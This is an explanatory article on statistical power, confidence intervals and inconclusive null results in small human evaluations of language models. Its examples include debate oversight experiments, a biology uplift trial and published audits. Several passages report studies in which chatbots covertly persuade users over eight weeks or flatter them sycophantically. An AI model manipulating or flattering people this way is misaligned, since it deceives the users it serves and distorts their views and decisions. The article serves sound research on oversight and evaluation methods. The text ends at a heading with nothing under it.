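# Statistical power and inconclusive null results in small human evaluations of language models

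## What small human evaluations measure, and what statistical power is

A human evaluation uses people's judgments or performance to measure a language model or a method for overseeing one. Researchers use one when no automatic score measures what they want to know, such as which of two answers is better, whether a reader can see through a false argument, or whether a chatbot makes a hard laboratory task easier. The people who give judgments are called raters, and a judgment is one rater's recorded decision about one item, which may be a prompt, a question or a task. People's time is expensive, so many of these studies use a few dozen raters or a few hundred judgments.

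In a small evaluation, chance can hide a real difference between two models or produce an apparent one. Statistical power is the probability that a study finds a significant result if a difference of a stated size exists. A study with low power will usually find no significant difference whether or not the models differ, so readers who take this result as proof that the models are equal will often be wrong.

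### Four kinds of study

In a pairwise comparison, raters see two models' answers to the same prompt and pick one. The result is a win rate, the share of comparisons that one model wins. For its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI recruited 25 people with backgrounds in defense, intelligence and law enforcement to ask two anonymized models, side by side, for help planning violent attacks. These raters judged gpt-5-thinking safer than the older o3 in 65.1% of comparisons.

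Raters can also give each output a number. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), two people scored written arguments from 1 (poor) to 10 (best possible), and the average was above 7. When such a study compares two conditions, the effect size is how large the difference in scores is, expressed in scale points or in standard deviations, the usual measure of how spread out scores are.

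Experiments on oversight measure how often a rater, called a judge, gets the right answer. An oversight protocol is a procedure for helping a person judge the work of a model that knows more than they do. In debate, the best-known protocol, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and the judge chooses between them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people answered questions about little-known developments in science and technology before and after reading such a debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Under consultancy, where a single model argues for one answer, accuracy fell from 51.25% to 48.75%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

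An uplift trial is a randomized experiment that tests whether access to a model improves people's performance at a task. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 novices to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Four people in the group with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five in the other group (6.6%). Trials like this often report the ratio of the two completion rates, which here is 0.79.

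Win rates, accuracy and completion rates are all counts of yes-or-no outcomes, so a single invented example can serve for most of the statistics.

### A worked example: 54 wins to 46

Two models, A and B, answer the same 100 prompts. For each prompt, a different person picks the better answer without knowing which model wrote which. Model A wins 54 times and model B 46 times.

The quantity of interest is the true win rate: the share that A would win over an endless supply of similar prompts and raters. The observed 54% is an estimate of it, and another 100 prompts with another 100 people would have given a somewhat different figure. The standard error measures how far such estimates typically stray from the truth. To derive it, score each judgment 1 if A wins and 0 if B wins. If A's win rate is *p*, a single score has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging *n* independent scores divides that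 variance by *n*, and the standard error is the square root of the result. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the same formula for yes-or-no scores on automatic benchmarks:

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = √(0.54 × 0.46 / 100) ≈ 0.050

The standard error is 5 percentage points, but the formula holds only for independent judgments. If ten people had each judged ten prompts, personal taste would have made each person's judgments resemble one another. The 100 judgments would then carry less information than 100 independent ones, and the real standard error would be larger than 5 points.

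Over many repetitions, estimates from samples of this size form a bell-shaped normal curve around the true value, and 95% of them fall within 1.96 standard errors of it. The 95% confidence interval is therefore 54 ± 1.96 × 5, or about 44% to 64%. The "95%" describes the method, not this interval. Schubert, Steinhilber and colleagues (2025) explain in *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* that if researchers repeated the experiment endlessly and computed an interval each time, 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. In the example, the data are compatible with A losing by a clear margin and with A winning almost two comparisons in three.

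OpenAI's interval was much narrower, from 63.7% to 66.5%. According to the formula, that precision requires roughly 4,500 independent judgments. OpenAI had only 25 people, so the interval is reliable only to the extent that adjusting the ratings by conversation and user accounted for clustering.

The p-value is the probability that a study like this one would give a result at least as lopsided as 54 to 46, in either direction, if the models were equally good and the true win rate were 50%. The observed win rate is 4 points above 50%, or 0.8 standard errors, and 42% of a normal curve lies further than that from its center, so *p* ≈ 0.42. The normal curve is an approximation; an exact calculation, which treats the judgments as coin tosses, gives 0.48. Both values mean that results this uneven are common when two models are equally good.

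The p-value of 0.42 is calculated by assuming that the models are equal, so it cannot be the probability that they are. Greenland, Senn and colleagues list this misreading first among 25 common ones in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (2016). They recommend also testing values other than "no difference" on the same data. Here a true win rate of 58% also gives a p-value of about 0.42, so the data fit 58% as well as they fit 50%. A rate of 55% fits better than either, with a p-value of 0.84. The 95% interval is, in effect, all the win rates whose p-values are above 0.05, and 50% is only one of them. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (2026), a systematic review of 55 studies, found that misunderstandings of all these quantities are widespread, even among people with advanced statistical training.

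### False positives, false negatives and power

By convention, researchers call a result significant when its p-value is 0.05 or less. In the example, the win rate must be at least 1.96 standard errors, or 9.8 points, away from 50%. The result is therefore significant if Model A wins at least 60 or at most 40 of the 100 comparisons.

A significance test can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a significant result when the models are equal, and the 0.05 threshold limits its probability to about 5%. A false negative is a non-significant result when the models differ. Power is the probability of avoiding a false negative when the models differ. It depends on the size of the true difference, so a power figure is meaningful only when the assumed difference is stated.

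If A's true win rate is 55%, the results of repeated studies would average 55 wins, with a standard error still close to 5. A needs a result almost one standard error above that average to reach significance, which happens in about 17% of studies. The other 83% would miss a real advantage. The exact coin-toss test requires 61 wins, which lowers the power to about 13%. The same calculation for other true win rates gives the following.

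| True win rate of model A | Chance that 100 independent judgments give a significant result |
|---|---|
| 50% (no difference) | 5% |
| 52% | 7% |
| 55% | 17% |
| 60% | 52% |
| 64% | 81% |
| 70% | 99% |

The usual standard for adequate power is 80%. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that a design would detect with that probability. For this study, it is a win rate of about 64%, or 14 percentage points above even. A team can calculate this before collecting any judgments. If it expects its new model to win 55% of comparisons, it can know in advance that 100 judgments will probably not be enough to detect the difference.

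*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) applies this reasoning to evaluating language systems. In a similar example, 65% of people prefer one of two dialogue systems. More than 80% of studies with 100 people would find this preference, compared with about 30% of studies with 25 people.

A significant result doesn't show that a study was large enough, because low power also makes significant results less reliable. If A's true win rate is 55%, A needs at least 60 wins to be significantly ahead, so every study that finds A significantly better reports a lead at least twice as large as the real one. About one in a hundred significant results would favor B, the worse model. Card and colleagues warn that such errors distort a whole literature when researchers publish mainly their significant findings.

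### Three meanings of "no significant difference"

The 54 to 46 result is not significant. The conclusions a team can draw from it depend on the smallest effect of interest, which is the smallest difference that would change a decision or conclusion. For example, a team might switch to model A if its win rate were 55% or more, and keep model B if that rate were 45% or less.

The interval from 44% to 64% contains 55% and 60%, as well as some values below 45%. This is an inconclusive null, a non-significant result whose confidence interval still includes differences that matter. The team has learned little except that an overwhelming advantage for either model is unlikely.

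Now suppose that a larger study collects 2,500 independent judgments and A wins 1,270 to 1,230. The win rate is 50.8% and the standard error is 1 point. The lead is again 0.8 standard errors, so the p-value is again 0.42. But the 95% interval now runs from about 49% to 53%, well inside the range from 45% to 55%. This is an informative null, meaning that the interval excludes every difference that matters, so the team can stop looking for a better model in this pair. The two studies have the same p-value but support quite different conclusions, and you can see this only from the intervals. Harms and Lakens (2018), in *Making 'null effects' informative*, survey several ways of establishing that an effect is absent or negligible. The closest to comparing an interval with a limit, as we did here, is the equivalence test. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*,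 recommend it for separating practical equivalence from inconclusive data.

A null can also come from a study too flawed to support either reading. If the software in the larger study shuffles the two answers left and right but a bug stops it from recording the order, half of A's wins are credited to B, and the win rate settles near 50% however much better A is. The interval would be narrow, so the result would look exactly like an informative null. Careless raters cause a milder form of the same problem: if half of them click at random, a true win rate of 60% appears as 55%. Greenland and colleagues point out that a p-value tests every assumption behind a study at once, so a large p-value may reflect a broken protocol as easily as a true absence of difference. Collecting more judgments narrows the interval but doesn't correct these errors.

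Published work can shift from one meaning to another within a sentence. Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate on one question improves judges' answers to a related question. After the debate, accuracy was 58.4% on the related question and 57.6% on the debated question. They took the close match to suggest that the benefit of debate transfers. The interval on the difference (debated minus related) ran from −15.0 to +13.3 points, so accuracy on related questions could be about 13 points lower, which would remove most of the 16-point gain that debate had produced. The benefit may transfer, or very little of it may, so the result is an inconclusive null.

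### Why the confusion matters in alignment

Researchers commonly read a null result as "no effect" wherever they use significance tests. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, examined 599 articles and estimated that between 76% and 85% of those discussing a non-significant finding treated it as the absence of an effect. Only 4% to 8% raised the possibility that the effect exists but the study failed to detect it. In alignment research, the same habit can lead to two opposite mistakes, both of which harm safety.

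One mistake is to discard a safety method that works. In a debate experiment, Parrish and colleagues compared judges who read arguments for both answers with judges who did not. With only a weak incentive to abstain, the 16 judges in the main task answered 74.8% of questions correctly without the arguments and 72.8% with them, and no difference was significant. Parrish and colleagues conclude in the abstract that for reading comprehension "debate is not a helpful format", though they allow that debate may help elsewhere, such as on highly technical tasks. Their title is just as firm as the abstract, and so is the title of an earlier paper by much the same team, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). But a lack of significance among 16 judges cannot by itself show that debate doesn't help, even for reading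 comprehension. To show that, the confidence interval would have to exclude every gain large enough to be worth having.

The other mistake is to declare a dangerous model harmless. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the 95% interval for the ratio of completion rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so access to the models might have cut novices' success to about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues call the trial underpowered because far fewer people finished the tasks than they had assumed when planning it. Even an informative null result would have applied only to the models in the trial, which date from mid-2025. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the participants' transcripts and found that those models frequently gave incorrect advice, while models from 2026 were more accurate.

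The usual thresholds allow a higher rate of false negatives than false positives. A study with a 5% false positive rate and 80% power has a 20% chance of missing a real effect of the size it was designed to detect, four times its chance of reporting an effect when none exists. That is reasonable when the main danger is publishing spurious findings. But in a trial of whether a model helps people make a virus, a false negative leads to the release of a model that does help them, while a false positive leads to unnecessary precautions.

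## How often published human evaluations are too small

Several teams have audited published papers and found that a comparison with 100 judgments, like the worked example, is close to ordinary practice. Auditors record how many raters and items each study used, then calculate which differences a study of that size would detect. For this calculation, they have to assume a true difference between the models, which nobody knows, and how much ratings vary from person to person and from item to item.

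### Audits of work from 2019 to 2022

The best-known audit is now dated. Card and colleagues searched the papers of EMNLP 2019, a major conference on language processing, for human evaluations that compared models. They focused on the most common kind, in which raters score outputs on a scale. From 41 papers, they extracted 117 comparisons between a new model and its strongest competitor. Raters judged 100 items or fewer in 69% of cases and more than 200 in only 18%. Most experiments (57%) collected three ratings per item.

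Since papers rarely report how much ratings vary, Card and colleagues estimated this from six large data sets in which many people had rated the outputs of several models. They rescaled every rating to run from 0 to 1 and fitted a statistical model that separates differences between raters, differences between items and leftover noise. From these fits they chose a high-variance setting, typical of most of the data sets, where the leftover noise had a standard deviation of 0.26, and a low-variance setting, where it was 0.16. For each combination of effect size, number of raters and number of items, they simulated 200 experiments and counted how many produced a significant difference in the right direction.

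In the high-variance setting, the most common design (three raters, 100 items) reached 80% power only if the true difference was at least 0.2, or 0.8 of a point on a five-point scale. Real models usually differ by less. In the six data sets, the largest estimate of how far a model's ratings lay from the average was 0.06. Even in the low-variance setting, detecting a difference of 0.05, or a fifth of a point, took ten or more ratings on each of 100 items. The main weakness is the small number of raters, because in the high-variance setting, differences in taste among three raters would keep the minimum detectable effect near 0.18 no matter how many items they judged.

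Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, argued that actual practice was even worse. Most researchers analyze ratings as equally spaced numbers, but the points on a rating scale are ordered categories, and the step from 1 to 2 need not equal the step from 4 to 5. In the paper's simulations, methods designed for ordered categories were better at detecting small differences, especially when ratings varied a lot.

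Other surveys of the period found studies of the same size. *Human evaluation of automatically generated text* (van der Lee and colleagues, 2021) found a median of 100 items, and 39% of the papers it surveyed used one to five raters. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022) examined 66 papers from three conferences held in 2021. It checked the statistical practice of 48 of them, of which 12 ran a significance test and none estimated an effect size and calculated power. Most used 100 items, apparently because other studies did.

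In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) used real judgments of 12 summarization systems on 500 news articles. They split reference summaries into single facts, and raters checked which of those facts appeared in each system's summary. The researchers then grouped pairs of systems by the gap in their ROUGE-1 recall, an automatic score for how much of the reference summary's wording a system reproduces, and calculated power for different sample sizes. The usual 50 to 100 articles reached 80% power only when the gap was above 5 points. For systems 1 to 2 points apart, power was about 20% with 100 articles and only about 50% with 500.

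The calculation uses the ROUGE gap as a proxy for the true difference in quality, and it assumes that every pair of systems truly differs. But researchers usually face small gaps. Four of the leading systems in the same data, for example, score between 43.8 and 45.5 on a related version of ROUGE.

### Practice since 2024

The most thorough recent audit is *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, by Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026). They read 284 papers that used people to evaluate longer generated texts, all from the main computational linguistics conferences of 2024 and 2025. The median study had 170 items and three raters, and the number of items ranged from 10 to 23,040. About 15% of the papers did not give the number of items, and 23% did not give the number of raters. Only 9% reported any statistical metrics, and none used a power analysis to choose its sample size. Mei and colleagues counted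 a detail as reported if a paper gave any information about it, so these figures probably overstate how well the papers reported their methods.

| Audit | Work examined | Typical size | Share reporting statistical tests or metrics | Power analyses found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card and colleagues | 97 experiments, 2019 | 100 items or fewer | 24% | 1 |
| Gehrmann and colleagues | 48 papers, 2021 | 100 items | 25% | 0 |
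| Mei and colleagues | 284 papers, 2024–2025 | 170 items | 9% | 0 |

The fall from 25% to 9% may not be a real decline, because the auditors chose different kinds of paper and defined their categories differently. Still, there is no sign of improvement, and the growth in sample size makes only a modest difference. In a pairwise comparison, one independent judgment on each of 170 items gives 80% power only if the better model's true win rate is at least about 61%, compared with 64% for 100 judgments. Having three raters judge every item would lower the threshold to 56% if all 510 judgments were independent, but judgments by the same three people are not independent.

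Benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions on which developers compare models, show a similar pattern. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks published between 2018 and 2024 and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most of these benchmarks score answers automatically, and only 13% used human ratings, so the 16% is better evidence of how the field in general handles chance than of how human studies do.

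Claims that a model is "superhuman" also depend on human scores. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 101 reports that introduced benchmarks of questions about images. About half (51.5%) gave no human baseline, and another 27.7% gave a human score without the number of participants, which is needed to calculate a margin of error. Only about one report in five gave both. In an experiment with 153 participants, Kang and colleagues also found that human accuracy on the same questions varied by as much as 24 points within one benchmark, depending on how long people saw the image and whether they read the question first. Thirteen of 20 models beat people who had only glimpsed the image, but only six beat people who knew the question and could take their time. A larger sample would not have determined which of these conditions to use as the human baseline.

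Studies in which people use a system, rather than only rate its output, also tend to be small. *SPHERE* (2025), a survey of 39 papers on systems in which people work with models, found only five with more than 30 participants. If 30 people each state one preference between two systems, the study has 80% power only when at least about three-quarters of all users prefer the same one.

Planning a better study is not especially hard. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) reports a user study of several methods for making models better at inferring what people think. The researchers first chose the weakest shared preference they wanted to detect, 0.10 on a scale from 0 (participants' rankings have nothing in common) to 1 (their rankings are identical). They needed 37 participants in one group and 30 in the other for 80% power, and they recruited 50 for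 each. They found no strong or consistent preference. Because they chose this threshold in advance, readers know roughly how strong a preference the study was likely to detect.

Nobody appears to have measured statistical power across human studies in alignment. The audits include only a little alignment work: 26 of the papers that Mei and colleagues read concern safety and jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safeguards), and 8.1% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review concern alignment. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three developers' reports on chemical and biological risk with a reporting standard and finds that many details are missing or reported inconsistently, but it does not examine what the developers' tests could detect. Uplift studies are larger than most rating studies, with a median of 110 participants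 across 16 studies, but the outcomes they measure can be rare, as in the virus trial. Alignment researchers recruit from the same pools on similar budgets, so their studies probably have the same problem, but this is an inference from neighboring fields.

### Why significant results from small studies mislead

When power is low, significant results also exaggerate the true effect and sometimes favor the wrong model, as the worked example showed. Statisticians call the exaggeration a type M (magnitude) error and a significant result in the wrong direction a type S (sign) error. In a 2014 paper, Andrew Gelman and John Carlin argued for assessing both.

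Card and colleagues describe how to estimate type M and type S errors by simulation. If model A's true win rate against model B is 55% and an evaluation has 100 independent judgments, each simulation draws model A's number of wins at that rate. Only results that differ significantly from 50% are kept. After many repetitions, the type M error is the average distance of the kept results from 50%, divided by the true distance of 5 points. The type S error is the share of kept results that favor model B.

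For a win rate, the answer also follows from the probabilities of coin tosses. If 1,000 teams ran this study with the exact test, which requires at least 61 wins for either model, about 865 would find no significant difference, 134 would find that A is better, and one would find that B is better. Among the 135 significant results, the average lead over 50% is 13 points, so a typical team with a publishable finding would report a win rate of about 63% and exaggerate A's real lead 2.6 times. The same calculation for other true win rates gives the following results.

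| True win rate of model A | Chance of correctly finding A better | Average lead in significant results | Exaggeration (type M) | Wrong direction (type S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4% | 12.5 points | 6.2 times | 12% |
| 55% | 13% | 13.0 points | 2.6 times | 0.7% |
| 60% | 46% | 14.2 points | 1.4 times | under 0.1% |
| 64% | 77% | 15.9 points | 1.1 times | under 0.1% |

The true lead in the table rises from 2 points to 14, while the average lead among significant results barely changes. A significant result from 100 judgments is therefore decent evidence about which model is better, unless the two are nearly equal, but very poor evidence about how much better it is.

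Type S errors become common only when power is extremely low. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) recounts Gelman and Carlin's example of a study with 6% power. Its significant results exaggerate the effect 9.7 times on average, and 24% of them have the wrong sign. A study with 100 judgments would have similar power if A's true win rate were about 51.2%. Few people would care about such a small lead, but a team that doesn't know the true win rate cannot tell that its study has so little power.

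Exaggerated estimates also lead to follow-up studies that are too small. The *Practical Guide* describes a medical researcher who uses an inflated estimate from a small trial to plan a larger one, recruits too few patients and then appears to refute the original finding. The same can happen in evaluations of language models. A team that wants 80% power to confirm a reported 63% win rate will collect about 115 judgments. If the true rate is 55%, the team needs nearly 800, and with 115 it has less than a one in five chance of a significant result. Readers may then conclude that the first finding was false, although it only overstated the size of the effect.

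One partial remedy is to shrink estimates toward zero, noisy ones more than others. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026), an overview of methods for comparing two versions of a product, explains that this shrinkage reduces type M error and does not depend on whether a result is significant. The right amount depends on how large such differences usually are. Overestimating their usual size can leave the bias in place or make it worse, and areas with few large studies provide little evidence of that size.

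### What the audits can and cannot establish

Power depends on the assumed difference, so if an auditor calls a study underpowered, the researcher can fairly object that the auditor assumed the wrong difference. If 80% of people prefer one chatbot to another, 25 independent judgments have 89% power to detect the preference. Gehrmann and colleagues cite a calculation that detecting a one-point difference on a 100-point translation scale takes 10,000 judgments, even from perfect raters. Almost every published human evaluation is underpowered for a difference that small, but most would have enough power if the models differed as much as the two chatbots.

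The objection is sound. The audits show which differences a body of research can detect, but they don't show that its published findings are false. Studies with three raters and 100 items can separate a good model from a bad one, but they will usually miss the modest gains that most new methods bring. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, likewise concludes from the 16% figure from Bean and colleagues that not every reported difference is noise, but many comparisons lack the analysis that a strong claim would need.

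The share of significant findings that are real depends on how often the compared models differ. If half of all compared pairs have a true win rate of 55% and the other half are equal, about 79% of significant results from an exact test on 100 judgments come from pairs that really differ. If only one pair in ten differs, the share drops to 30%. With 80% power and the usual 5% false positive rate, these shares would be 94% and 64%. Low power is therefore most harmful where real differences are rare, such as when a team tries many small variations on a method and reports the ones that worked.

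Card and colleagues advise against calculating a study's power from the difference it observed, even though this would avoid the argument about assumptions, because the result only restates the p-value. It also overstates the power of studies with significant results, whose observed differences are too large for the reasons just given. Card and colleagues instead looked for signs of selective publication in their 117 comparisons. If researchers publish small studies mainly when the results are impressive, small studies should report larger effects than big ones. They found a slight tendency in that direction, but it was not significant (*p* = 0.32), so their data neither establish the bias nor rule it out.

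Published p-values are another way to check whether studies are too small. When a study has exactly 80% power to detect the true difference, its estimate is on average 2.8 standard errors from zero, and about a quarter of such studies should produce a p-value of 0.0005 or less. A literature with far fewer p-values that small is either underpowered for the differences it studies or often compares models that do not differ. Running this check on human evaluations requires their p-values, but more than 90% of the papers that Mei and colleagues read report no statistical metrics.

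## Deciding what size of difference the study must be able to see

A team has to choose the difference it wants to detect before it can work out how many judgments it needs. Halving that difference quadruples the number of judgments. Detecting a true win rate of 64% takes 100 independent judgments. Detecting 57%, which is half as far above 50%, takes about 400, and detecting 52% takes about 4,900. If the result is null, the team also needs the chosen difference to tell whether the null is informative or inconclusive.

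A team that doesn't choose the smallest difference its study must detect still sets one when it chooses a sample size. If it collects 100 judgments because that is all it can afford, it has in effect decided to disregard any result closer than 60 wins to 40.

Teams usually base the target difference on the decision at stake, earlier studies, experts' forecasts or a pilot. Only the decision shows which differences matter. The other sources help predict the likely difference, and those predictions are often too large.

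### Starting from the decision

*Sample Size Justification*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, advises researchers to begin with the smallest effect of interest. A team can find it by asking what it would do if the true difference were 1 point, then 5, then 10, and noting where its answer changes. In *Determining the Smallest Effect Size of Interest*, Riesthuis, Otgaar and colleagues (2026) gave 57 memory researchers materials for this task, and most arrived at a figure.

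The method fails when people choose the figure to suit their budget or their results. In the example of 54 wins to 46, the interval ran from 44% to 64%. A team that announces afterwards that only win rates below 35% or above 65% matter can relabel this inconclusive null as informative without collecting more data. Teams should therefore write down the figure and their reasons for it before the study starts.

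An honestly chosen difference can also be too small for any affordable study to detect, so it is better to check this before paying raters. Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, calculated how many judgments are needed to rank two translation systems. When the systems are close in quality, the number is prohibitive even for a hypothetical rater who makes no errors.

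### Earlier studies, forecasts and pilots

Type M errors and selective publication make published effect estimates too large on average. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that replications in the social and behavioral sciences typically find effects less than half the size of the originals. A team that chooses its sample size to detect the original effect would then recruit less than a quarter of the people it needs. *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation* (Gelman, Krefman and colleagues, 2026) points out that pooling many studies does not remove the bias, because the pooled studies were subject to the same selection.

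An earlier study may also have measured something different from the planned one. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for everyday tasks. Some got a chatbot that, for eight weeks, slipped in arguments against their view of universal basic income whenever the conversation allowed. Others used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. That conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, while the eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved them by 0.034. A stealth trial sized from experiments on open persuasion would have recruited about 1% of the people needed. Even the actual trial had 80% power only for effects of about 0.05 standard deviations or larger.

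Forecasters also overestimated effects on average in *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025), which analyzed 53,298 forecasts of results from 100 research projects. Expertise in a field did not make forecasters more accurate, and the more confident ones did worse. The average forecast still predicted results fairly well, so asking many people is safer than relying on one expert.

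Experts can also get the direction wrong. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,510 participants made decisions such as how to invest money, in some cases after talking to a sycophantic chatbot, one that tends to flatter users and agree with them. Of 249 experts, 82.3% predicted that the chatbot would drive people with opposite leanings further apart, but it brought their choices closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. The survey had drawn the experts' attention to sycophancy first, which may have made their error worse.

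Language models are now useful forecasters of experimental results. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the registered plans of experiments and compared their forecasts with results released later. The median error of GPT-6 Astra was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. For a yes-or-no outcome near 50%, an error of 0.053 is a little under 3 percentage points. A team can use a forecast this accurate to check whether a 20-point gain is realistic, but not to tell a 2-point gain from none. In *Prediction Tournament*, a contest for such forecasts, the Agency Fund cautions that models trained on published research inherit the bias in that research.

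A pilot avoids the bias of the literature, but it is too small to estimate an effect. Gelman and colleagues imagine a medical pilot in which 94 of 100 treated patients survive, compared with 90 of 100 untreated ones. The estimated benefit is 4 points with a standard error of 4, so anything from −4 to 12 points fits the data. If the true benefit is 1 point, a trial would need 16 times as many patients as one planned to detect a 4-point benefit.

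A small pilot can misestimate how much a protocol helps. Suppose a new oversight protocol truly raises judges' accuracy from 70% to 75%, and a pilot collects 50 independent judgments under each of the old and new protocols. In about a quarter of such pilots, the new protocol would do worse than the old one, and the team might abandon it. In about one in eight, it would appear to gain more than 15 points. If the team then planned a study to detect a gain that large, it would collect less than a ninth of the judgments it needs to detect the true gain. Pilots are better for finding confusing instructions and broken software, and for learning how long each judgment takes.

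For teams that still need to guess the likely effect, Gelman and colleagues suggest taking the effect on a person for whom the method works as intended and dividing it by four. They assume that half the participants get no benefit, perhaps because they ignore the intervention, and that the rest get half the ideal effect on average. A protocol that should help an attentive judge by 20 points would then help the average judge by 5. The divisor is a rough default, and a team that knows its participants can replace both assumptions.

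### What large studies have found

A few recent experiments on persuasion and sycophancy were large enough to measure modest effects. The largest is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Across three experiments, 76,977 people in Britain talked with language models and rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured whether people signed real petitions. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested whether warnings make people harder to persuade. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives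 with a model that either took their side or did not.

| Study and comparison | Sample | Estimate | 95% interval or p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026): petition signing, persuasive or neutral chat | 9,950 responses | +19.7 points | *p* < 0.001 |
| Velez and colleagues: one openly persuasive chat or a neutral one | 1,406 people | 0.36 SD | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Velez and colleagues: eight weeks of stealth persuasion or none | 2,566 people | 0.034 SD | 0.00 to 0.07 |
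| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025): prompt to use facts or a basic prompt | 76,977 people in all | +2.3 points | 1.8 to 2.8 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025): arguments tailored to the person or not | 76,977 people in all | +0.4 points | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Orchinik and Rand: warning about AI persuasion or none | 3,208 people | 48% less persuasion | 37% to 60% |
| Cheng and colleagues: feeling in the right (7-point scale), sycophantic model or not | 800 people | +1.03 | 0.81 to 1.26 |
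| Conlon and Schwardmann: gap between opposite leanings, sycophantic chat or none | 1,510 people | −0.22 SD | −0.28 to −0.15 |
| Conlon and Schwardmann: wanting the same chatbot again, GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o | about 10,000 chats | +5.6 points | *p* < 0.01 |

(SD = standard deviations.)

The largest persuasion effects come from comparing a persuasive conversation with none. Differences between two versions of the same thing are usually much smaller. A persuasive conversation with the March 2025 release of GPT-4o moved opinions by nearly 12 points, but that release was only 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 release. Most human evaluations compare two models or two protocols, so the smaller figures are a better guide to the difference to expect. Sycophancy had a larger effect in Cheng and colleagues' experiment, but they had built their two models to contrast. The effect also depended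 on the setting. When 804 other people read about someone else's conflict and an AI's response to it, the difference in how much they felt in the right was 2.07, twice as large as in the live conversations.

The outcome matters as much as the comparison. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that prompting a model to use facts was among the best strategies for raising support for a petition but the worst of eight for getting people to sign it. They also report no correlation between effects on support and effects on signing across 15 versions of the conversation (*r* = 0.05), but with only 15 points the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.5, so this null result is inconclusive.

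Preferences between successive models vary widely. In OpenAI's comparison, gpt-5-thinking won 65.1% of the time against o3, with raters judging safety, which developers train for directly. Leaderboards based on users' votes often report ratings on the Elo scale. On this scale, a lead of *d* points corresponds to a win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). A 100-point lead therefore means a win rate of 64%, which a study can detect with 100 judgments, while a 10-point lead means 51.4%, which requires more than 9,000.

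*Principles and Guidelines* advises teams without better information to plan for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. That range suits a comparison of open persuasion with no persuasion, but it is optimistic for most other comparisons. A study with 80% power to detect an effect of 0.35 standard deviations at the usual 5% significance threshold has only about a 22% chance of detecting an effect of 0.15, which was the effect of persuasive conversations on support for the petitions.

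### Finding a benefit and ruling out a harm

When a study looks for a benefit, the team can use the likely effect to decide whether to run the study. If a new protocol must gain 10 points to be worth adopting but will probably gain only 2, the team may do better to improve the protocol before testing it.

In a study meant to rule out a harm, the smallest effect of interest should be based on how much harm people could tolerate. A team that expects no harm cannot use the expected effect to choose the study's size, because no study is large enough to detect an effect of zero. Medical researchers use the term "non-inferiority trial" for a study that tests whether a new treatment is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance.

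The conclusion drawn from the stealth persuasion trial depends on that margin. Velez and colleagues also treated support for a monthly payment of $1,500 as a vote in an imaginary referendum. Stealth persuasion shifted the vote by 1 point, with an interval from −1.6 to 3.7. Suppose an election authority could not accept a hidden campaign that shifts the national vote by 1 point or more, and one voter in three uses the chatbot. A shift of 3 points among users would then be too large. The interval includes 3 points, so the trial does not rule out the harm. If the authority had instead based its margin on the 21-point shift that one open conversation produced, the same interval would have looked like proof of safety. Velez and colleagues consider the effect modest but add that effects of this size could matter in a close election.

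### A worked choice for an oversight protocol

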